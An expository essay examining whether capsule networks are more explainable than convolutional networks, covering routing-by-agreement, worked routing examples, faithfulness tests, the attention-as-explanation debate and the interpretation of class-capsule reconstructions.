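# Are capsule networks more explainable than convolutional networks?

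## Capsules, routing and the parse tree

A capsule network is a neural network for recognising images whose basic unit is a capsule, a small group of neurons, instead of a single neuron. Each capsule outputs a vector or a matrix intended to represent one visual entity, such as an eye, a pen stroke or a whole digit, along with properties such as its position, size or slant. Geoffrey Hinton and his co-workers developed the idea over roughly two decades. Most later work starts from the network in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which was trained on handwritten digits. In that network, one layer of capsules is meant to represent parts and the next layer wholes, and an iterative procedure called routing-by-agreement assigns parts to wholes separately for every image. If routing works as intended, the assignments form a diagram of the image, showing, for example,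 that a particular loop and stroke make up a 9. Several groups have since argued that this diagram explains the network's decision, and that convolutional networks, the standard design for images, provide nothing like it.

### Convolution, pooling and explanations after the fact

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters across an image. At each position, the filter multiplies the pixels under it by its weights and adds up the products. A simple non-linear function then turns the sum into a number that measures how strongly the filter's pattern is present there. The numbers for all positions form a feature map. Filters in the next layer run over these maps, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layers turn the final maps into one score per class. Because the same filter runs everywhere, the network can detect a pattern anywhere in an image, even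 if it learned that pattern from only one corner of the training images.

A pooling layer often follows. Max-pooling, a common kind, splits a feature map into small blocks and keeps the largest value in each. A block with the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.0 and 0.2 becomes 0.9, and later layers cannot recover which of the four cells held it. Pooling is used because it makes the network tolerant of small shifts. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Wang (2011) argue in *Transforming Auto-encoders* that after several rounds of pooling, the positions of high-level features are too uncertain for the network to compute the precise spatial relations, such as those between a nose and a mouth, that it needs to recognise whose face it is.

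CNNs are hard to explain more because of their features than because of pooling. In their survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) point out that a filter in a high layer usually responds to a mixture of patterns, such as both the head and the tail of an object, so an observer can't tell from a large value which part the network has detected. High accuracy doesn't show that a network uses the relevant features either. In one of their examples, a CNN labels face photographs with attributes such as "lipstick". Masking the mouth or pasting in a different one hardly changed the lipstick score, because the network was relying on other regions of the face.

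People mostly explain CNN decisions post hoc, by running a second method on the trained network. Some of these methods, such as Grad-CAM, compute the gradient of a class score with respect to the image or a feature map and display it as a heatmap. Others, such as LIME, search for the image regions that most affect the output. In both cases the second method produces the explanation, which may not match what determined the output.

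### Where the parse tree comes from

In linguistics, a parse tree splits a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words, and every word belongs to exactly one phrase. In *Learning to Parse Images* (1999), Hinton, Ghahramani and Teh applied this structure to images. They argued that in the correct reading of an image of opaque objects, each part belongs to at most one object, so "images need parse trees, not parse DAGs" (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, would allow a part several parents). They also insisted that the tree has to differ from image to image. Earlier models had used the same tree for every image, so the tree could not be a parse of any particular one.

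Their model, the credibility network, gives every unit a hidden variable that identifies its single parent, and inference yields a probability for each candidate parent. They trained a small version, with 256 pixels, 64 middle units and 4 digit classes, on single digits only, then tested it on 120 images in which two digits lay exactly on top of each other. Its error rate was 21.7%, compared with 19.2% for the third author, who took the same test by eye. Because the model had a probable parent for each pixel, it could also separate the two digits, with mixed success. Even at this early stage, then, they intended the parse tree to be something people could read and use.

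"Transforming Auto-encoders" introduced capsules in 2011. Each capsule outputs the probability that its entity is present and a set of instantiation parameters, which may include the entity's pose, lighting and deformation relative to a standard version. As the entity moves, the probability should stay the same while the parameters change with the movement. The poses of parts can then be used to test whether they form a whole. Multiplying the pose of a mouth by a fixed matrix that relates mouths to faces gives a prediction of the face's pose, and the pose of a nose gives a second prediction in the same way. If the two predictions match, the mouth and nose are in the right relation to form a face. In a scrambled face, both parts are present but their predictions conflict. Hinton and colleagues did not train this second step. Their networks learned only first-level capsules, from pairs of transformed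 images, with the transformation supplied as an extra input.

In 2017, Sabour and colleagues presented a complete capsule system, along with a metaphor that later authors often return to. They assumed that the parse tree of each image is "carved out of a fixed multilayer neural network", as a sculptor carves a figure from rock. A program that parses a sentence allocates memory for new nodes as it goes, but a neural network has a fixed set of neurons, so all the possible nodes exist beforehand. The capsules that become active for a given image are the nodes of its tree, and routing links each of them to a parent in the layer above.

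Hinton later proposed GLOM to avoid reserving capsules for nodes. In this design, described in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (2021), a node is an island of identical vectors. *Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (2022) also uses islands of agreement, and bases its claim to interpretability on the explicit hierarchy they form.

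### The 2017 network, layer by layer

The input is a 28-by-28-pixel image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The first layer is an ordinary convolution with 256 filters of 9 by 9 pixels. The second is also a convolution, but the network groups its outputs into 8-dimensional vectors, with 32 vectors at each position of a 6-by-6 grid. These 32 × 6 × 6 = 1,152 vectors are the primary capsules. Sabour and colleagues note that this layer can be viewed as a convolution with an unusual non-linearity. The leaves of the parse tree are therefore CNN features in groups of eight, and nothing in the training forces a group to represent a part that a person would recognise.

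The last layer holds ten class capsules, one per digit, each with 16 dimensions. The length of a class capsule's vector lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the score of that digit. Training penalises the capsule of the correct digit when its length is under 0.9 and, at half weight, the capsules of absent digits when theirs exceed 0.1. A decoder of three fully connected layers takes the 16 numbers of the correct capsule and redraws the input from them. The squared pixel error enters the loss with the small weight of 0.0005, to encourage the capsule to keep the digit's instantiation parameters. (The decoder also lets researchers alter one of the 16 numbers and see how the drawing changes.)

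Routing happens between the 1,152 primary capsules and the ten class capsules, and nowhere else. Write $\mathbf{u}_i$ for the output of primary capsule $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_j$ for that of class capsule $j$. Each primary capsule first casts a vote for every class:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} = \mathbf{W}_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{ij}$, with 16 rows and 8 columns, comes from training and is the same for all images. The coupling coefficients are different: the network computes them afresh for every image. They come from scores $b_{ij}$, all of which start at zero, through a softmax:

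$$c_{ij} = \frac{\exp(b_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(b_{ik})}$$

With ten classes every coefficient is 0.1 at the start. The votes for a class then go into a weighted sum, and a "squashing" function shrinks the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction:

$$\mathbf{s}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{v}_j = \frac{\|\mathbf{s}_j\|}{1+\|\mathbf{s}_j\|^2}\;\mathbf{s}_j$$

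Finally each score goes up by the scalar product of the vote and the output it helped to produce:

$$b_{ij} \leftarrow b_{ij} + \hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_j$$

The cycle then repeats from the softmax. Sabour and colleagues recommend three passes, so the coefficients used for the final output have been updated twice.

The softmax sums over the classes, separately for each primary capsule. A coefficient of 0.9 therefore means that nine tenths of a primary capsule's vote goes to the class, not that the capsule supplied nine tenths of the evidence for the class. Each primary capsule adds its coefficient times its vote to the class capsule, so two with equal coefficients can contribute very different amounts if one vote is long and the other short.

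Routing made little difference to accuracy on single digits. With three passes, the network reached an error of 0.25% on the MNIST test set, against 0.39% for a CNN with more than four times as many parameters. Sabour and colleagues also trained a version with a single pass, in which the scores are still zero when the network computes its output, so all coefficients equal 0.1 and there is no parse tree. Its error was 0.29%, or about four more mistakes on 10,000 test images. Routing mattered more for pairs of digits whose bounding boxes overlap by 80% on average, where the error was 7.5% with one pass and 5.2% with three. The single-digit result weakens the view that the assignment of parts to wholes explains the network's decision, but it doesn't refute it, because a network trained with three passes may well depend on coefficients that a network trained with one pass doesn't need.

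*Matrix Capsules with EM Routing* (Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, 2018) replaces most of the 2017 design. Each capsule outputs a 4-by-4 pose matrix and a separate activation between 0 and 1, so the length of a vector no longer has to represent a probability. A vote is the pose matrix times a learned 4-by-4 matrix. Routing uses the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, treating the votes as data points and each higher capsule as a Gaussian distribution. It alternates between refitting the mean and variance of every Gaussian to the votes currently assigned to it and reassigning each vote according to how well the active Gaussians account for it. A higher capsule becomes active when its votes form a tight cluster. The paper criticises the 2017 design on three grounds: the squashing function is unprincipled and rules out a sensible objective for the routing to minimise, the measure of agreement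 barely separates a good match from a very good one, and vector poses need far larger transformation matrices. The main change for reading a parse tree is depth, because this network has four layers of capsules and routes between each adjacent pair. On smallNORB, a set of grey-level images of toys, its error was 1.8%, against 5.2% for the paper's own CNN.

### One routing update by hand

A toy example with three parts and two possible wholes, A and B, shows how the 2017 routing procedure changes the edges of the parse tree. Votes are two-dimensional, and each part starts with a coefficient of 0.5 for each whole.

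The votes for A are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their weighted sum is (1, 0.5), which squashing turns into roughly (0.50, 0.25). The votes for B are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 1). Two of them cancel, the sum is (0, 0.5), and the output of B is (0, 0.20). The scalar product of each vote with the matching output gives the new scores, and the softmax gives the new coefficients:

| Part | Vote for A | Vote for B | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | New coefficient towards A |
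|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.67 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Every part now sends more of its vote to A than to B, as it should, since two of the three votes for A coincide. But part 1 still sends only 57% of its vote to A and the other 43% to B, and part 3 splits its vote almost evenly. A second update moves the coefficients to about 0.65, 0.82 and 0.51. With these, the third pass gives A a length of 0.71 and B a length of 0.30. The lengths are far enough apart to classify the input clearly as A, but the coefficients still don't define a clear parse tree.

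Part 3's vote for B points in exactly the same direction as B's output, while its vote for A is more than 60 degrees away from A's output. Its coefficient is still larger for A, because the scalar product grows with the length of the output as well as with the match in direction, and A's output is longer. An edge can therefore be strong because the part fits the whole or because the whole's output is already long, and the coefficient alone does not show which.

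Sharpening an edge is harder with ten classes. Class capsules always have length below 1, so a vote of length 1 gains less than 1 in score per update. If the part casting that vote has no agreement with the other nine classes, two updates can raise its coefficient from 0.1 to at most about 0.45. A sharper edge needs longer votes or votes that disagree outright with the other classes. The learned matrices can produce both, but only measurements on trained networks can show whether they do.

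### A tree one level deep, and two claims about it

With a single routed step, the tree for an MNIST image consists of a class capsule at the top and up to 1,152 primary capsules directly beneath it. A person might parse an 8 into two loops and each loop into strokes, but the 2017 network has no layer that could represent the loops. *ParseCaps* (2024), a later attempt at deeper trees for medical images, describes it as a basic two-layer structure. A softmax never returns exactly zero, so all 11,520 links between parts and classes are present in every image at some strength. A tree in the ordinary sense appears only when somebody sets a threshold or keeps just the strongest link of each part. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues therefore speak of "fuzzy edges" in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023). They write that parse trees had raised hopes for interpretable models, but report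 that no parse trees emerged in the networks they trained.

The strong form of the claim about explanation is that the parse tree itself explains the decision, so the active capsules and coupling coefficients give the reasons for the output and no further tool is needed. Shahroudnejad, Mohammadi and Plataniotis (2018) argue in *Improved Explainability of Capsule Networks* that capsule networks "intrinsically construct a relevance path", which makes a separate backward pass unnecessary. They reason that routing drives the coefficients of irrelevant capsules towards zero and raises those of the responsible ones, leaving a chain of parts and wholes. In their example, a face detector has five capsules for facial features that are all active but cast conflicting votes, and this conflict explains why the face capsule stays short.

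The detector is hypothetical. Shahroudnejad and colleagues trained a variant of the MNIST network with two-dimensional class capsules, and their experiments examined redrawn digits and the runner-up class in misclassified images. They did not extract or test a relevance path. The formulas also don't guarantee the near-zero coefficients on which the argument relies. In the toy case, the weakest link still carried 18% of a vote after two updates. Their paper also states the normalisation the opposite way from Sabour and colleagues, with the coefficients for one class summing to 1 over all the parts. If that were so, a coefficient could be read as a part's share in the class, which is closer to what an explanation needs than the quantity Sabour and colleagues defined.

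*Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) turns the strong claim into a procedure for mapping an object's parts. The procedure starts at the capsule of the predicted class, follows the connections backwards, and multiplies the activity of each lower capsule by its coupling coefficient. Including activity solves a problem with using the coefficients alone, which don't measure how active each part is. The thesis presents the resulting map as a "built-in explanation" and contrasts it with Grad-CAM, whose weights come from gradients and so require a backward pass.

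The weaker claim is that capsules are easier to study than the features of a CNN. In *Analyzing the Explanation and Interpretation Potential of Matrix Capsule Networks*, Bondarenko, AL-Tawalbeh and Oramas write that the architecture has the "potential of being more explainable and interpretable" because it represents concepts in a hierarchy and encodes the characteristics of a class as pose parameters. After experimenting with EM routing, they described the routing coefficients as a good first step towards an explanation method, not as an explanation in themselves. Zhang and Zhu's position is less clear. Their survey lists capsule networks among models whose middle layers have clear meanings, but the evidence it reports, dimensions that control stroke thickness or skew, comes from the class capsules in the last layer of the 2017 network.

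The strong form of the claim is about faithfulness, and it is false if the tree is nearly the same for every image or if changing the tree can leave the decision unchanged. The weak form could still be true in both cases, since a 16-dimensional class vector might be easier to study than a layer of mixed filters. Testing that comparison requires a CNN examined with the same methods and just as thoroughly, which Bondarenko and colleagues did not include in their experiments.

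## What counts as an explanation of a capsule network

People who call a capsule network explainable may mean that we can describe what it has learned or that we can justify its individual predictions. *Towards the Characterization of Representations Learned via Capsule-based Network Architectures* (Tawalbeh and Oramas, 2023) calls the first "interpretation" and the second "explanation". For example, saying that a certain dimension of the capsule for the digit 9 controls stroke thickness is interpretation, while identifying the strokes that made the network classify a particular image as a 9 is explanation.

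Good evidence for an interpretation of a capsule network isn't automatically evidence for an explanation of its output. Rotating a class capsule's vector without changing its length would make the decoder draw a different digit, but it wouldn't change the score, which is the length. A perfect account of what the direction encodes could therefore still not explain why the network classified an image as a 9. The weaker claim that capsules are easier to study than CNN features is mostly about interpretation, while the claim that the parse tree gives the reasons for the output is about explanation.

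### What authors have offered

The oldest candidate for an explanation is the set of class-capsule dimensions, which Sabour and colleagues gave names such as "stroke thickness" based on the decoder's reconstructions. The reconstructions have also served as explanations. Shahroudnejad and colleagues reconstructed misclassified digits twice, from the capsule of the predicted class and from that of the true class, and argued that the input's resemblance to both reconstructions explains the mistake. Other authors use routing paths as explanations. Tawalbeh and Oramas find a path by keeping the primary capsules with the largest coupling coefficients, and in one version they keep only those with coefficients above 0.4.

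*Interpretable Graph Capsule Networks for Object Recognition* (Gu and Tresp, 2021) replaces routing with an attention mechanism that weights image positions separately for each class, and displays the weights as a map. A fifth candidate is a list of named attributes. Tawalbeh and Oramas describe iCaps, a model that explains a classification by the concepts in its active capsules and needs extra supervision during training to keep the concepts distinct.

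Coupling coefficients and attention weights are built-in explanations because the network computes them on the way to its decision. A reconstruction isn't built-in in the same sense, because the decoder runs on the class capsule after the network has computed the scores. Deleting the decoder from a trained network would leave every classification unchanged. A routing path is partly built-in, because the network computes the coefficients but an analyst chooses the threshold and the number of capsules to keep.

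Researchers also use post-hoc methods to explain some capsule networks. Tawalbeh and Oramas mention a capsule model for chest diseases whose designers inspected it with Grad-CAM, and a protein classifier whose designers explained its outputs by altering atoms in the input and measuring the effect.

Cynthia Rudin argued for built-in explanations in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) reports that she defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of a decision, which need not be faithful. She prefers interpretability, which is harder to achieve because it requires giving people an overall understanding of how inputs relate to outputs. Her terms therefore don't match those of Tawalbeh and Oramas. Her preference makes sense because a post-hoc model that is simpler than the network must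 differ from it on some inputs, and a person who sees only the explanation can't tell which ones.

Rudin's example of an interpretable quantity is the coefficient in a linear regression. It has the same value for every example, and multiplying it by its variable gives exactly what that variable adds to the result. A coupling coefficient also comes from the model itself, so using it as an explanation doesn't require trusting a second model. But it changes from image to image, and it does not measure what a part adds to the result.

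### Five tests

Any explanation of a capsule network needs units with a stable meaning. If a primary capsule responds to a loop in one image and to a stray edge in another, a strong link from it to the class capsule for 9 doesn't show which feature mattered. Retraining is another check. If the same architecture, started from different random weights, classifies equally well but gives a different path for the same image, the path at best describes one trained network, not the digit.

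The structure should also change when the parts of the input change. A path that is the same for a 3 and a 7 is not a parse of either. But moving a digit slightly shouldn't change which kinds of part belong to it. Testing this requires comparing capsule types rather than individual capsules, because the 36 primary capsules of one type share their weights across the grid, and a loop that moves a few pixels may show up in a neighbouring capsule of the same type.

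The most important test of an explanation is whether deleting the parts it cites changes the output more than deleting an equal number of uncited parts. But a network may fail on damaged input only because it wasn't trained on such input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this by defining faithfulness with two conditions. "Agreement" requires the explanation's scores to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and "validity" requires that the model was trained on the kind of altered state the interventions produce. Setting half of the primary capsules to zero in an ordinary capsule network fails the validity condition, so any resulting drop in accuracy is hard to interpret.

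People must also be able to use the explanation. One test would be whether people who see the routing path can predict the network's output on a new image, or spot its errors more often than people who see only the input. This would be better than asking whether people like the explanation because, as Wiegreffe and Pinter note, earlier studies found that rationales generated after the fact increase users' trust in a system.

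Finally, a CNN of similar size and accuracy has to do worse on the other tests. If it passed them too, capsule networks would be no more explainable than CNNs.

### Coefficients and contributions

The formulas of the 2017 network give an exact answer to the question of how much each part adds to a class. Let $\mathbf{d}_j$ be a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as $\mathbf{s}_j$, the weighted sum of votes for class $j$ before squashing. The length of any vector equals its scalar product with its own direction, and a scalar product with a sum is the sum of the scalar products. It follows that

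$$\|\mathbf{s}_j\| = \mathbf{s}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_j = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\bigl(\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{j|i}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the projection of the vote onto the capsule's direction. Each part contributes its coefficient times this projection, and the contributions add up exactly to the length. Squashing preserves the order of vector lengths, so the class with the longest vector before squashing also gets the highest score.

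The earlier example with three parts and two wholes shows how much a coefficient can differ from a contribution. With the coefficients from the first update, the second pass gives A a vector of about (1.24, 0.51), with length 1.34, and B a vector of (0, 0.58).

| Part | Coefficient towards A | Projection of vote on A's direction | Contribution to A | Share of A's length | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
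| 1 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 39% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 46% | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 15% | 0.49 |

Part 3 sends 51% of its vote to A but supplies only about 15% of A's length, because its vote points mostly in another direction. In the third pass its coefficient is still 0.51, but its share drops to about 11% because A's direction has turned further towards the votes of the other two parts. A path made by keeping every coefficient above 0.4 would include all three parts without showing that part 3 contributes much less than the others.

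Part 2 sends a third of its vote to B, which makes B shorter because the vote points against B's direction. Coupling coefficients are never negative, so they can't show that a part counts against a class.

Vote length also matters. A nearly inactive primary capsule produces votes close to zero, so its agreement scores barely change and its coefficients stay near their starting value. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* proposes multiplying the coefficient by the lower capsule's activity, which helps with inactive capsules. But that product still leaves out the vote's direction, so part 2 would be counted as supporting B.

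Coupling coefficients show how the network divided one part's vote among the possible wholes. They can help show where a part was assigned, for instance when two digits overlap and each stroke could belong to either. But a coefficient may not depend only on the image. Sabour and colleagues set the starting scores to zero on MNIST, but their method also allows the network to learn them along with the other weights. Learned starting scores depend on the type and location of the two capsules and are the same for every input.

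### Two limits of the decomposition

The decomposition treats the coefficients as fixed, although each depends on all the votes. Deleting part 3 from the example and rerunning the two passes raises part 1's coefficient towards A from 0.57 to 0.62 and lowers part 2's from 0.67 to 0.62, even though neither part has changed. A's length before squashing falls only from 1.34 to 1.24, about half of the 0.20 listed for part 3 in the table, because A's vector now points straight along the two remaining votes. B's length falls to zero because its two remaining votes cancel.

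Deleting part 3 lowers A's squashed score from 0.64 to 0.61 and B's from 0.25 to 0. This makes the decision for A clearer, even though more than half of part 3's vote went to A and its contribution to A was positive. The 15% figure correctly describes how A's vector is made up, but it would be misleading as a reason for choosing A over B. To explain that choice faithfully, one has to consider how each part affects both classes, then check the answer by removing parts and running the routing again.

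The other limit comes from the convolutional layers beneath the capsules. Each primary capsule of the 2017 network receives input, through two convolutions, from a patch of 17 by 17 pixels, more than a third of the image. An analyst who sees a large contribution from one primary capsule can locate the patch but can't tell which strokes in it mattered. The convolutional layers contain about 5.3 million of the network's 6.8 million parameters, not counting the decoder. To explain what happens in them, an analyst needs gradients, masking or another post-hoc method, just as with a CNN.

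### The dispute over attention weights

Language researchers have already argued at length over whether a weight inside a network can explain its output. An attention layer computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each input word and adds up the words' vectors in those proportions. Sabour and colleagues describe routing as "a parallel attention mechanism", but the two kinds of weight are normalized differently. The attention weights for one output sum to 1 over the inputs, while the coupling coefficients of one part sum to 1 over the outputs. An attention weight is therefore a share of what an output takes in, which is closer to a contribution than a coupling coefficient is, but even attention weights turned out to be doubtful explanations.

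Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reported that learned attention weights often don't correlate with gradient-based measures of a word's importance. They also found that randomly shuffling a trained model's attention weights often left its prediction nearly unchanged, and a deliberate search found very different weights that gave equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention modules don't provide meaningful explanations.

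Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation results convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and changed them separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that a trained model could produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides *an* explanation, and that the existence of another one doesn't make it false.

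Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments partly contradicted their argument. They trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while making the attention weights as different as possible from the original's. On four datasets, these models performed about as well as the originals, with weights that differed on average by more than half of the maximum possible distance. But the differences were smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. The new weights were also less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler network that reads each word on its own. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) of 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the new ones and 0.40 with equal weights. On a similar task about anaemia, the original and new weights did equally well.

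Their easiest experiment to repeat with capsules sets all attention weights to the same value. This lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes data. Where the drop is negligible, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same control for a capsule network is uniform routing. On single MNIST digits, results differ little between one and three routing passes, which suggests that this dataset is also a poor test of explanations based on routing coefficients.

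Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention doesn't carry over to the strong claim that a parse tree contains the reasons for the output, so that no other tool is needed. Someone who says that attention gives one useful view of a decision can accept that other weights would have led to the same output. The same possibility is harder to reconcile with the strong claim about trees. An equivalent experiment would train a second capsule network to match the first one's class scores while pushing its coupling coefficients as far as possible from the first one's. If it succeeded, the two networks would give the same answers with incompatible trees.

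Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) later measured the gap between weight and contribution in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They wrote the output of attention as a sum of weights times transformed vectors, much like the sum of votes in a capsule, and measured the length of each product. In BERT, a widely used language model, the marker that separates two passages gets very large weights but contributes little because its transformed vectors are so short. The larger this marker's weight, the shorter its vector tended to be (correlation −0.69), so the weight alone was most misleading when it was large.

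Removal tests support the same conclusion. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance and counted how many deletions it took to change the decision. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient predicted their importance better than ranking by attention alone.

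The question is still open for current language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased four models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. Two of the models showed no effect, one seemed to get worse, and the results for the fourth roughly cancelled out. The models were small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only at short distances. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why language models sometimes use a word they were told not to use, and finds nearly identical attention patterns in failures and successes. It cautions that attention weights are "a *routing* signal, not a direct indicator of information use". Practitioners still use them as explanations, sometimes with a check. For example, *Explainable Statute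 Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) removes the sentences with the highest attention scores from a legal case and looks at how the prediction changes.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention more faithful, along with an objection from Bastings and Filippova, who asked why anyone should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist. Advocates of built-in explanations for capsules need to answer this objection, and Gu and Tresp provide part of an answer. They used small patches of random noise to cover the pixels that an explanation ranked highest, step by step, and measured how quickly the class score fell. Their attention maps did better than four gradient-based methods and needed no backward pass. But one of those methods, integrated gradients, did worse than a random ranking on a dataset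 of clothing images, so the competition was weak. Gu and Tresp also ran the comparison only on their own capsule networks, so it doesn't show whether a CNN with the same kind of attention would produce equally good maps.

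## Reading the class capsule through its reconstructions

For an image of a 5, the class capsule of the 2017 network outputs 16 unlabeled numbers. To find out what they stand for, Sabour and colleagues ran an image through the network and set every class capsule except the correct one to zero. (When the label is unknown, the longest capsule is kept.) They then changed one of the 16 numbers in steps of 0.05 from −0.25 to 0.25, and the decoder redrew the digit at each step. This gives a row of eleven pictures for each dimension, and a person names the dimension by looking along the row and deciding what is changing.

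Sabour and colleagues expected this to work because the decoder receives the capsule of only one digit. It can redraw a 5 accurately only if those 16 numbers encode how one person's 5 differs from another's. In their pictures, stroke thickness, skew and width changed from row to row, and one of the 16 dimensions almost always controlled the width. Other dimensions affected only part of a digit. For a 6, one changed the length of the upper stroke and another the size of the loop.

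Two of the six rows they published have double labels, "scale and thickness" and "width and translation", and they noted that some dimensions combine several global variations. They didn't claim that the capsule was disentangled, with one property per dimension, but some later authors do. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* (2021) describes the 2017 capsules as disentangled and makes the same claim for a new design, based on a figure of redrawn digits.

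### Other datasets and other capsule networks

*Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks* (2021) repeated the procedure on four datasets. On MNIST it found dimensions for thickness, height, width and skew in all ten digits, and others specific to one digit, such as the curl at the lower left of some 2s. On SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, the dimensions mostly changed the colour, which is a real property of the image but is irrelevant to which digit it shows. Reconstructions were much worse for colour images and for classes whose members vary a lot, possibly because the decoder was too shallow.

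Small capsules are easier to read. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) used capsules with 64 to 160 dimensions and found that changing a single dimension barely altered the reconstruction. In a further experiment with 8-dimensional capsules, the changes were readable.

The reconstructions don't depend on routing either. *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations* (2019) removed routing and still obtained separate rows of reconstructions for stroke thickness, rotation, local skew and width. The network without routing also reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the one with it. Readable dimensions are therefore not evidence that a network has assigned parts to wholes.

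### Measured ranges and mixed properties

The range of ±0.25 is arbitrary. If a capsule has length 0.9 and its 16 entries are equal in size, each entry is 0.225, so adding 0.25 to one more than doubles that entry. If the length is still 0.9 but one entry is 0.4, adding 0.25 to that entry makes the vector longer than 1. The squashing function keeps every capsule shorter than 1, so the decoder then reconstructs a digit from a vector that no image could have produced. In other networks the same range can be too narrow.

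Tawalbeh and Oramas therefore measured the values that class capsules actually take. Across all digits, these values ranged from −0.55 to 0.5 on MNIST and from −0.6 to 0.6 on SVHN, about twice the usual range. They then replaced each entry in turn with twelve values across the measured range. In two more recent capsule networks, the usual range produced barely visible changes, while the measured range produced clear rotations and deformations.

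The wider range also showed that changing a single dimension often altered rotation and thickness together, for example in the digits 1 to 4. The same dimension could also encode different properties for different digits. Some dimensions still changed rotation and thickness together, or brightness and shape, when Tawalbeh and Oramas repeated the test on the digits 2, 8 and 9 with each digit's own range. This check matters because a range covering all the digits may be too wide for some of them. The entries for a 6, for instance, never fell below about −0.1. Tawalbeh and Oramas, who published the study in *Neurocomputing* in 2025, concluded that capsule networks may be interpretable but that their representations are not disentangled.

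Their evidence for mixed dimensions is visual, like the earlier evidence for clean ones, and they didn't compute a disentanglement score. But a few rows in which two properties change together are enough to refute the claim that every dimension controls one property, while a few clean rows can't establish it.

The 2017 training objective gives no reason to expect each dimension of a capsule to represent a single property. Suppose we multiply all the matrices that produce votes for the digit 5 by the same 16-by-16 rotation matrix. This rotates every vote for 5 and the capsule's output in the same way, so the scalar products between them stay the same, as do the coupling coefficients and the capsule's length. If we also apply the reverse rotation to the decoder's input weights for 5, the reconstructions don't change. The two networks classify and reconstruct every image identically and have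 the same training loss, but a property that had its own dimension in the first network may be spread over all 16 in the second. Details of the optimisation may still favour some axes in practice.

Hu and Liu (2022), in *β-CapsNet*, also suspect that standard class capsules are entangled because nothing in training constrains them enough. They add a third term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{margin}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \beta\,I(x;z)$$

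Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between the image $x$ and the capsule $z$, which measures how much information the capsule contains about the image. A larger $\beta$ reduces this information, so the image has to be reconstructed from fewer, more general features. Mutual information is hard to compute, so Hu and Liu replace it with an upper bound that compares the capsule's distribution to a normal distribution. In practice, they push the capsule's mean towards zero. They report better disentanglement than in ordinary capsule networks.

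The decoder helps explain why a dimension's meaning changes from class to class. The 2017 network's decoder has 160 inputs, 16 for each digit, so the third dimension of a 2 and the third dimension of a 7 pass through different weights. Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues (2019) built a deeper capsule network, *DeepCaps*, whose decoder receives only the selected capsule, through the same inputs for every class. They say this guarantees that a dimension represents the same property in all classes. "Guarantees" is too strong, because the decoder is non-linear and the effect of one dimension can still depend on the others, but sharing the weights removes one obvious source of inconsistency.

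### Length, direction and the class score

Even perfectly disentangled dimensions would leave a more basic problem. The class score is the capsule's length, and the square of the length is the sum of the squared entries:

$$\|\mathbf{v}_j\|^2 = v_{j1}^2 + v_{j2}^2 + \dots + v_{j16}^2$$

The class score is the length of the capsule's vector, so it does not depend on the signs of the entries. Suppose one entry is 0.225 for a thick stroke and −0.225 for a thin one. In a capsule with 16 entries of equal size, reversing that sign turns the vector by 29 degrees, enough for the decoder to draw a visibly different digit, but the length stays at exactly 0.9.

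*Quantum Capsule Networks* (2022) comes close to demonstrating this, although for a different kind of network. It rotates a capsule's quantum state, which leaves the length of the state vector unchanged. As the rotation angle grew, the reconstructed digits became thicker, narrower or more tilted.

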